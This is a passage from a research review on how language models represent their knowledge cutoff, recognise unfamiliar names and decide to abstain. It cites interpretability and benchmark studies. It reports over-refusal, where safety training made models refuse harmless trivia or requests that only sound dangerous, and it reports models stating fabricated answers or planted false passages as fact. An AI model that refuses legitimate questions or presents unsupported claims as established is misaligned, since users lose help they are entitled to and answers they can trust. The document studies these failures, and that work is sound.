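To separate these effects, the researchers retrained OLMo2-1B on altered SFT data. In one version, they removed the 24% of examples that contained a number of 1000 or more. The resulting model answered 2021 to every prompt, but with a probability of only 19.0%. A control model trained on the original data answered 2023 with a probability of 47.5%. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers agree across prompts, but not to produce 2023. The model presumably got 2021 from pretraining, although the remaining examples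 might have hinted at the period without naming a year, for instance by mentioning the pandemic.

In eight other versions, the researchers added a constant between −35 and +200 to the years in the SFT data. The stated year was within one year of the target every time. With 200 added, for example, it was 2223. A developer could apparently get a model to state almost any year by choosing the SFT examples. If stated cutoffs work the same way, that would help explain how models from other companies could have ended up repeating ChatGPT's cutoff.

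The researchers also tried to find which parts of OLMo2-7B produce the year it states. They switched off five layers at a time, for one token at a time, and measured how much this changed the probability of a year beginning with "202". In the associative task, the most important places had been the year itself in early layers and the final token in late ones. With prompts such as "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", the important places differed from prompt to prompt. The largest change often came from switching off the first token, whatever it was, which is a common side effect of how models distribute attention.

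They conclude that the stated year has no consistent causal pathway. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the verbs. A shared pathway could exist even though one method failed to find it. They also appear to have used the base version of OLMo2-7B. If so, they looked for a mechanism before SFT had given the model a stable answer.

### Changing one year without the other

A deployed model often doesn't have to remember the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) documents that the chat templates of many open models insert today's date into the hidden prompt, and that Llama's also adds the model's cutoff. To test the effect of such a line, the Stanford researchers gave versions of OLMo2-1B the system prompt "The current year is [target year]" for each year from 1900 to 2250.

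One version was trained with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023 throughout SFT. It stated the target year exactly in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7%. The misses were large, and the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 across all the targets. A version without this training stated the right year about half the time, and its verbs shifted no further in response to the target year.

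The researchers also tested the models with shifted SFT data and two kinds of weight editing. The table lists five of their eight targets. Each cell gives the stated year first and the associative year second.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted SFT data | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
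| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Shifted SFT data seems to move the verbs forward somewhat, but not backward. One possible reason is that pretraining data contains many sentences like "In 2010 there was" and very few about 2040, so a forward shift has fewer examples to override.

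Even the forward movement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers compared each model's tenses, for every year from 1900 to 2250, with those of an ideal model that uses the past tense before the target year and the future tense from then on. A perfect match scores 0, and always giving both tenses equal odds scores about 0.69. The models with targets of 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, which is worse than equal odds. Both models favored the past tense until the switch, so their bad scores must come mainly from later years, where they presumably went back to the past tense.

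Only the edit aimed at the verbs reliably moved the present year they implied, bringing it within six years of all eight targets. Its training sentences used other wording, such as "During [year] she", and covered most of the years between the old present and the new one, so the edit came close to rewriting the tense for each year separately. The year the model stated remained at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year worked perfectly, but left the year implied by the verbs between 2020 and 2023. The paper reports each edit on its own, so a single model might still be able to hold both edits.

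The split also appears in models other than OLMo2. The researchers repeated the prompting test, without retraining, on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year for every target, but their associative years matched for about 1% of targets or fewer. Qwen3.5-27B also stated every year correctly, and its associative year matched 53.3% of the time. That is far from perfect, but it suggests that prompting can move the trace at least somewhat. None of the other eight models reached 40% on this measure. Size was a poor guide to performance, since the largest Gemma did worse than the 12-billion-parameter one on both tasks. These figures count only exact matches, so some of the low scores could include near misses.

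The researchers cite *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) as a possible explanation for why a little fine-tuning doesn't disturb the verbs. Inside a model, the representations of successive years lie along a smooth curve. The paper attributes this to how often dates appear near each other in text, which depends mostly on the time between them. Many other words also vary with time, and they reinforce the structure. In simple word-embedding models, the months kept their circular arrangement even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two of them. This evidence is only indirect, because the experiment changed training statistics and did not test prompts.

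### Recognising the future

Older experiments established that models can date past events. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on Llama 2's activations to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when the New York Times published headlines. For the largest model, the probes accounted for 84%, 89% and 75% of the variation in those dates. But none of the dates was later than 2020, and Llama 2's training data runs to 2022, so every event was in the model's past. A model can put such events in order without any notion of the present.

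Attempts to find a model's reference point for "now" have given scattered results. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how similar pairs of years are, expecting years near the present to seem the most distinct from one another. This method put the present at 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, though they caution that other factors influence these estimates. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had an associative year of 2022, so this method and the verb-based one probably measure different things.

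Activations can also carry information about when a model learned about an event, not just when the event happened. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of invented names, one set after another. They could then use probes to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy.

The most direct evidence on how models represent past and future comes from Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that probes could separate past from future events with about 90% accuracy. Such a figure can overstate how much a probe reveals about the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to classify questions as being about something before or after the cutoff, and it was 98.2% accurate. But classifiers given only features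 of the question's text scored 94–95%, because nearly every question about a later event named its year. Most of the probe's success could therefore come from the date in the question.

A date in the question may also make the model abstain. Kazei's 784 questions included 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff, and Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of those wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, many of which Kazei had written to provoke refusals. To abstain on a question about a 1968 award winner it doesn't know, the model would need a signal tied to the particular name or topic.

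## How a model registers that a name or topic is unfamiliar

An obscure award winner's name may be rare in the training data or absent from it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal that marks such names. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest as too ambiguous.

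### Directions for known and unknown names

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, so Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j .$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j(x)$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing $x$ and the number of directions in use, so most directions are inactive for any given token. The active ones often correspond to something a person can name. After training, researchers work out what each direction means by looking at the text that activates it.

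For each direction, the researchers measured how often it was active on the last token of unknown names and subtracted the rate for known names. A direction that separates known from unknown names only for basketball players might have more to do with basketball than with knowledge, so they ranked directions by their worst score across the four types of name. The highest-ranked directions were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one direction is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown", on "20 Angry Men" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

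Across a large body of web text, the activity of these directions had almost no correlation with the probability of the word, so they probably don't just reflect how easy a word is to guess, as the end of a famous title is. They also responded to songs released after the models' training cutoff. In the small Gemma, the unknown direction was active on 53% of 283 such titles and the known direction on 6%. At least 41% of the titles therefore activated neither, so the signal misses many gaps in the model's knowledge.

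To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained further to hold conversations and decline some questions. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. When they added the unknown direction, the small Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. With the known direction, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering, but on average this direction reduced refusals only slightly.

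The steering was about twice as large as the activation, which is a crude intervention. A more convincing test altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the known direction didn't reduce refusals.

The directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". When the researchers added the unknown direction to a known name, these heads attended less to the name.

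The sparse autoencoders learned their directions from the base model, before any chat training. The base model had no examples of an assistant declining to answer, yet these directions control when the chat model declines. Chat training seems to have attached refusals to a distinction the model already made. This is some evidence that abstention training teaches more than a list of questions to refuse. A few thousand examples can cover only a limited number of names, but a refusal that depends on the direction for unknown names can extend to names that appear in none of them. This doesn't establish self-knowledge, because the names a model knows are mostly famous ones, and a general sense of fame would produce much the same results.

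The signal also has little influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed the answers only slightly.

### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, leans towards refusing to answer by default, and that a familiar name cancels the refusal. They built an approximate copy of the model from about 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than the model's own parts, and traced which features contributed to a response. They then tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

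When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it has no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation with an assistant activate this group, as do features for unknown names, which are apparently also on by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate others for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

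The researchers could make the model guess when it didn't know the answer, or fail to answer when it did. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made it name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism helps explain an answer the model made up without any intervention by the researchers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it chose a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name weakly activated the known-name and known-answer features, which held back the refusal even though the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model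 declined to name a paper. Once the refusal is held back, the model has to produce something, and a well-known paper from the right field is a plausible guess.

This account rests on a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The circuit is probably real, but it only partly determines whether Claude refuses.

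The default refusal also seems to belong to the assistant rather than the underlying text predictor. Without the conversation format, Claude continued the sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball". A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found no default refusal in that base model either. The post also gives a reason to doubt that every model has a simple switch. Turning off 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin made "basketball" much less likely, but turning off the same number of random features had about the same effect.

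### Why unfamiliar names still get answers

Many assistants answer questions about names they can't know. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up 200 subjects for each of 15 kinds of question and asked four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about them. Invented names are a reasonable stand-in for obscure ones, since *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave similarly on nonexistent concepts and rare real ones.

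How often a model invented an answer depended on the kind of fact in question. One model placed the made-up star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius and the made-up Tedoso Hall in the United States. Lu and colleagues suspected that some answers are easier to produce because a simple rule connects the subject to the answer inside the model. For each kind of fact, they took real examples and fitted a map

$$\hat{o}=Ws+b$$

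from the subject's representation $s$ to the answer's representation $o$. They then measured how much closer the map's output was to the right answer than the subject itself was. The better the map worked, the more often the model invented an answer for made-up subjects, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Constellations and countries fit well, while company chief executives and people's fathers fit worse.

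A more ordinary explanation is that there are few constellations and countries to choose from, so guessing is easy. The researchers' checks suggest that the map has an effect beyond this, but they couldn't fully separate the two, and they didn't intervene on the models to test the mechanism. On either explanation, an unfamiliar name makes a refusal more likely, but the model can still answer when an answer is easy to produce.

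### From the name to the whole question

A signal for whether a name is familiar also doesn't indicate which facts a model has learned. A model may be able to give a player's birthplace but not his height. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study from Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a given question correctly. The researchers called this estimate P(IK), for "I know".

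Researchers sampled 30 answers from the model for each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They trained an extra output, read at the last token of the question, to predict the label. In the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, this output separated known from unknown questions well, with an AUC of 0.864.

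The estimate, P(IK), carried over unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a story-completion test, where the estimate was low for almost every question. But it did respond to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before it. Training had included no such articles, and a memorised list of hard topics would not produce this rise.

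Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for any model. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions that only A got right and 40.8% on those that only B got right. Model B averaged 47.7% on the questions that only B got right and 40.9% on the others. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but it differed by only about six percentage points between the two sets of questions. Much of its success probably comes from recognising difficult questions in general.

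More recent work tries to get an estimate without training. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, prompt a model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question accurately, then read the probability of "Yes" before it writes anything. They take the same reading at earlier layers and at the last few tokens of the question, and combine the results:

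$$\mathrm{IC}=\sum_{n}\sum_{l} w_n^{(l)}\,P\big(\text{Yes}\mid h_n^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $h_n^{(l)}$ is the activation at token $n$ and layer $l$, and the weights $w$ are largest near the final token and layer. The method takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate an answer, so it could help a system decide when to search the web.

Chen and colleagues report that this score outperforms several alternatives across trivia, science and maths questions. On trivia with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the score's AUC was only 0.647, about the same as the plain probability of "Yes" at the last layer (0.649). Kadavath's trained estimate did much better on the same trivia dataset, though with a far larger model. A yes-or-no question may be a poor way to measure the internal signal, which would fit Gemma's tendency to answer "yes" about unfamiliar names.

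*Purging the Gray Zone* uses an internal signal to choose training examples for abstention. Sorting questions by the model's answers, as the usual recipe does, counts a lucky guess as knowledge. The paper's method, GeoDe, first trains a probe on the activations for 10,000 questions, which gives a dividing surface between known and unknown. For any other question with activation $x$, the signed distance from that surface is

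$$d(x)=\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned values. Questions near zero fall in a "gray zone" where known and unknown overlap. GeoDe keeps only the quarter of questions farthest from the surface. It trains the model to answer those on the positive side and to write "I don't know" for the rest.

GeoDe's gains are modest. On a score that combines answering known questions with declining unknown ones, Llama 3 8B rose from 74.4 with the usual labels to 77.1 with GeoDe on trivia, and from 58.7 to 64.0 on search-engine questions that weren't part of the training. On trivia, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 with the usual recipe, 73.3 with the probe's labels when ambiguous questions were kept, and 77.6 with GeoDe, which drops those questions. In that model, the benefit seems to come from dropping them. The paper calls the probe's output the model's internal belief,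 but the probe learned from right and wrong answers.

### Whether safety refusals use the same machinery

An assistant may begin a reply with "I'm sorry" because it doesn't know a phone number or because it won't share it. To find out whether these two kinds of refusal work alike internally, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four similar requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each set contains one request about something fictional or impossible to verify, one that is unsafe or intrusive, and two close variants that a model should answer.

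Subtracting the average activation for the answerable variants from the average for the refused requests gives a direction for each kind of refusal, knowledge and safety. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). They separated mainly in the last layers, where the knowledge direction favours words such as "presently" and the safety direction favours words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model selects refusal first and the reason later.

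A probe trained to detect safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues take this to mean that safety refusals rely more on the part that the two kinds of refusal share. But a probe can identify knowledge refusals just by detecting a made-up name, which wouldn't help it identify safety refusals, so the difference may partly reflect how the researchers built the questions.

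Released models learn the two kinds of refusal at different and often undisclosed stages of training, which might affect how much the two overlap. The researchers therefore trained versions of three models under the same settings, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals. The similarity changed little, from 0.794 to 0.745 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.711 to 0.699 in Gemma 2 9B. The asymmetry between the probes also remained when the researchers reversed the order. Training order therefore probably doesn't explain these results, although the models had already learned some refusals before the experiment.

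Training on one kind of refusal also increased the other kind in all three models:

| Model | Trivia questions refused, before and after safety training | Harmful requests refused, before and after knowledge training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2%, 32.3% | 21.4%, 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5%, 40.0% | 12.3%, 24.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.2%, 41.9% | 57.1%, 70.0% |

In Llama, nearly all the extra trivia refusals replaced correct answers. The share of correct answers fell by 14.6 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers barely changed. Safety training apparently made the model more inclined to refuse but no better at recognizing which questions it couldn't answer.

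When Llama was given knowledge training and then safety training, it refused 15.2% of a set of harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous. When the order was reversed, it refused 74.8% and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. This is consistent with both kinds of training pushing the model towards refusal, and the later knowledge training amplifying that push. But the reversed order also lowered Llama's scores on general knowledge and maths tests, so some of the change may come from broader damage to the model.

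### A familiar name with a missing fact

A familiarity signal can catch the made-up names in these experiments much more easily than a new event involving a famous person. For example, a model whose data ends in September 2024 can answer "Nicolás Maduro: who was president before him?" But if someone asks it "Nicolás Maduro: where is he now?", it has no record of his capture in January 2026.

These models process text from left to right, so the activation on "Maduro" depends only on the words up to that point, which are the same in both prompts. Any signal read at the name is therefore identical, whether or not the model has the fact. If Lindsey and colleagues' account applies, his name activates the known-name features, these suppress the refusal, and the model answers with the place it most associates with him, probably Caracas. Familiarity alone then can't reveal this kind of gap, though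 this is an inference, since none of these experiments tested new events involving famous people.

The closest evidence comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. One of their examples is the wrong answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside him in the training text. To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 were associated errors.

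Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct recall. Existing detection methods separated them from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Refusal training worked on 33% of the associated errors and 82% of the others. Some of this difference arises because the researchers selected associated errors for their dependence on the name. But the similarity to correct recall also appeared in tests that didn't use the blocked connection.

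Even among the most popular subjects, 34% of Llama's answers were errors of the more detectable kind, while 14% were associated errors. Signals based on the whole question may help detect some errors that familiarity with the name doesn't reveal. Ferrando and colleagues found one such signal in a small Gemma chat model, just before its answer begins. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.732, and it is also active on news text such as a report that a fire's cause "remains under investigation". A date in the question could also help, since the refusals Kazei recorded were all for events after the cutoff, but questions like "where is he now?" don't include a date.

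## What models say when asked beyond their knowledge

Internal signals of missing knowledge help a user only if they affect the reply. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured only the replies. In August 2026 they put 3,000 English questions to 14 models from six companies, with web search turned off, and scored how often each model withheld an answer it should not have known. Their benchmark, EHQ-3000, is named after the score it produces, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient.

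The questions come in four groups of 750. One group is about people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works that the researchers invented. Another is about events after every tested model's cutoff, in areas such as politics, sport and economics. A third is about real things that few texts mention, and each question has a source that confirms the answer. For the last group, the researchers produced short documents on subjects such as finance and medicine, replaced the one passage containing the answer with "REDACTED", and asked for the missing value.

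A model can handle the document questions, unlike the others, by reading the page, where a visible marker replaces the missing passage. It doesn't need any access to the limits of its own knowledge.

### How the score works

A program sorts every reply into one of four classes using fixed rules: an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong one. In a separate turn, the model states its confidence from 0 to 100. If there are $n$ replies, of which $A$ are abstentions, $H$ hedged, $C$ correct and $W$ wrong, the three sub-scores are

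$$\mathrm{EHQ}_1=\frac{A+H}{n},\qquad \mathrm{EHQ}_2=1-\frac{W}{n},\qquad \mathrm{EHQ}_3=1-\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{C+W}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big| .$$

$\mathrm{EHQ}_1$ measures restraint, and $\mathrm{EHQ}_2$ measures how often the model avoids stating something false. $\mathrm{EHQ}_3$ measures calibration, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy. To compute it, the researchers sort the unqualified answers into ten bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The composite is $0.30\,\mathrm{EHQ}_1+0.45\,\mathrm{EHQ}_2+0.25\,\mathrm{EHQ}_3$.

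Suppose a model gets ten questions, abstains on six, answers one correctly and three wrongly, and states 80% confidence in each of its four answers. Its restraint is 0.6 and its avoidance of falsehood is 0.7. It is right on 25% of its answers, so its confidence and accuracy differ by 0.55 and its calibration score is 0.45. The composite is 0.18 + 0.315 + 0.1125, or about 0.61.

Abstentions are excluded from the calibration results because the models' confidence figures for them meant different things. The prompt told models to report 0 if they hadn't given an answer. They did so between 7% and 80% of the time, and some reported 95% or more, presumably because they were confident that declining was right.

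### Results for 14 models

The composites ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Restraint | Avoiding falsehood | Calibration | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
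| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

GPT-5.4 mini gave an unqualified answer to 72% of the questions, and 63% of all its replies were both unqualified and wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined far more often, but its confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were right. A user of GPT-5.4 mini would see many more false answers, but could filter out some by asking the model how sure it was.

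Anthropic's four models took the top four places, including Claude 3 Haiku, which is small and now old. Their lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. When people classified a sample of 560 replies, they found that the program had understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, but by less for the Claude models than for the others. The same four models still came first with the human labels.

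The results also provide little evidence about the strongest models as people use them, because Şenol and colleagues rejected any reply for which the provider reported reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes before its answer. This excluded two newer Gemini models, whose reasoning they couldn't turn off. Drafting an answer and reconsidering it might lead a model to abstain more often, or it might lead the model to justify a guess. EHQ-3000 provides no evidence on which is more likely.

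### General caution and sensitivity to gaps

Models that did well on invented names also did well on recent events (a correlation of 0.95) and on obscure facts (0.91). Scores on recent events and obscure facts correlated at 0.82. Scores on the document questions had no detectable correlation with scores on any of these three groups (−0.21 to 0.02).

One possible explanation is that a single ability covers gaps in time and gaps in topic. A model with a good internal signal for missing knowledge would decline to answer questions about an invented institute and last month's election for the same reason. The other is that models differ mainly in how readily they decline to answer any question. A model that declines often would then score well on all three groups without recognising any particular gap.

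The difference comes down to what a model does when it has the answer. Its sensitivity to gaps can be written as

$$P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{answer missing})-P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{answer known}).$$

A model that abstains on 80% of the questions it can't answer and 10% of those it can has a sensitivity of 70 percentage points. A model that abstains on 80% of both has a sensitivity of zero, and its abstentions come from general caution. EHQ-3000 would give the two models the same restraint score, because it estimates only how often a model abstains on questions it can't answer.

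The benchmark counts every question as unknown, including those about obscure facts, although the models gave unqualified correct answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions. Leaving calibration aside, abstaining on a question earns 0.75 of the available credit, while answering it correctly earns 0.45. A model that abstained on everything would get full marks for both restraint and avoiding falsehood. It would have no composite score, because calibration can't be computed without answers, but answering a single obscure question correctly with 100% confidence would give it a composite of 0.9999.

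The document results are some evidence that general caution is not the whole explanation. A model that abstains readily should also do so when a document lacks the answer, so the scores should have risen together. But most models did well on the documents, so those scores varied less and a correlation would be harder to detect. With only 14 models, the correlation between scores on documents and on invented names could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.55 to 0.31.

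The high correlations are weak evidence for a shared ability too. The four Anthropic models among the 14 lead the overall ranking, so much of the pattern could reflect how Anthropic trains its models to reply. Caution can also spread from one kind of question to another, as Son and colleagues found when safety training made Llama refuse more trivia questions. The most likely explanation is a mix of caution and sensitivity, but we can't tell from these scores how much each contributes.

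### What paired questions add

For documents, Şenol and colleagues ran the missing comparison by restoring the redacted passage in 259 cases and asking the same questions again. Across all models, the models withheld an answer in 96.6% of replies when the passage was redacted, and 99.2% of replies were correct when it was restored. General caution can't explain this sensitivity of about 96 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini answered all 259 questions correctly with the passage restored, so poor reading can't explain its low composite score either.

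Nothing similar exists for the other groups. A fair test would pair each invented institute with a real one, each recent event with one from before the cutoff, and each obscure fact with a common one. If the models with the largest difference between paired questions about institutes also had the largest difference on events, that would support the idea of a single ability. A model could pass the event pairs by abstaining whenever a question mentions 2026, but giving the same question to two models with different cutoffs would avoid this.

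*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) comes fairly close to this comparison for events, although its data were collected to study something else. Five models answered 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' cutoffs, and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. Each question came with a short news-style passage written by Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt invited the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to reply with a fixed phrase if neither was enough.

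When the passage didn't contain the answer, GPT-5.1 abstained on 5.3% of questions about earlier events and 59.7% of those about later ones. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 31.6% to 62.4%, and the other three models also abstained much more often on later events. The instructions were the same throughout, so a fixed level of caution can't explain the rise. LLMLagBench similarly found that Grok-4's abstentions rose sharply at the end of its knowledge. The models may still have been responding to dates in the questions, and they often answered when they should have abstained. GPT-5.1 could answer only 4.6% of the later questions without a passage, so most of its answers to the other 40% were presumably wrong.

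### Accepting a false passage

In the Maduro case, ChatGPT rejected a true report about an event after its cutoff. Lai and Huang mainly studied the opposite failure, accepting a false report. For every question, Gemini wrote a passage supporting a specific wrong answer. The prompt warned the tested model that the passage might be incorrect and told it to give the answer it believed if the passage contradicted that answer.

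The table shows how often models gave the planted answer, in percent. An answer counts as known if the model answered correctly when asked without a passage.

| Model | Earlier events, answer known | Earlier events, answer not known | All earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 76.4 | 42.7 | 92.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 53.8 | 33.9 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 | 93.4 |
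| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 92.8 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 94.0 | 82.1 | 94.1 |

All five models accepted false claims about later events more often than about earlier ones. Even within the earlier period, they were much more likely to accept a false claim when they couldn't supply the answer themselves. This suggests that an event's date matters largely because it affects what the model knows.

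One question is whom Joe Biden picked to lead the US health department in December 2020, and the false passage names Julián Castro. A model that has learned about Xavier Becerra's nomination has a reason to doubt the passage. An older model has no competing answer for an appointment made in 2026, so it can check only whether the passage is coherent and plausible, and a passage written to read like news is both. On later events, GPT-5.1 gave the correct answer from 86.9% of the true passages and the planted answer from 92.0% of the false ones, so it apparently had almost no way to tell them apart.

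When a model doesn't know the answer, using the passage is often reasonable, and a person who had missed the news would probably do the same. The harm comes from presenting the passage's claim as established fact. Lai and Huang's prompt made this unavoidable because it allowed only the final answer, so models couldn't add "according to this passage". The adoption rates therefore measure which answer a model picks, not whether it could have described its evidence honestly.

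Telling the models to check the passage didn't solve the problem. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base their answers mainly on it. With this prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted fewer false claims about later events (60.9%, down from 71.6%), but its accuracy with true passages fell even more, from 71.6% to 56.0%. It abstained in nearly all the cases where it stopped giving a false answer, and also on 290 questions it had previously answered correctly. Claude had become more cautious without getting better at recognising which passages were false. o4-mini accepted more false claims with the prompt, 94.2% of them.

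A prompt that warned of deliberately misleading passages and prioritized the model's own knowledge worked well when the model had relevant knowledge. GPT-5.1's acceptance of false claims fell from 33.1% to 12.9% on earlier events it knew about, but was still 54.1% on earlier events it didn't know about. On the newest half of the later questions, o4-mini still accepted 75.2% of false claims.

Gemini wrote the passages and judged the replies, and nobody checked its judgments by hand. GPT-5.1 also judged a sample of 200 replies and agreed with Gemini on 92% of them, so judging errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as GPT-5.1's. None of the tested models is newer than GPT-5.1, and later ones could behave differently.

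### Scores of leading models in late 2026

More recent results come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The benchmark subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, which removes the reward for guessing that most accuracy tests create. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

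If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $w$ the share of wrong ones, the net score and the hallucination rate $h$ are

$$\text{net}=100\,(c-w),\qquad h=\frac{w}{1-c}.$$

A hallucination rate of 70% means that the model gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions it failed to get right. Those wrong answers may be a small share of the whole test. Readers can use any two of the published figures to work out how often a model was right, wrong or neither.

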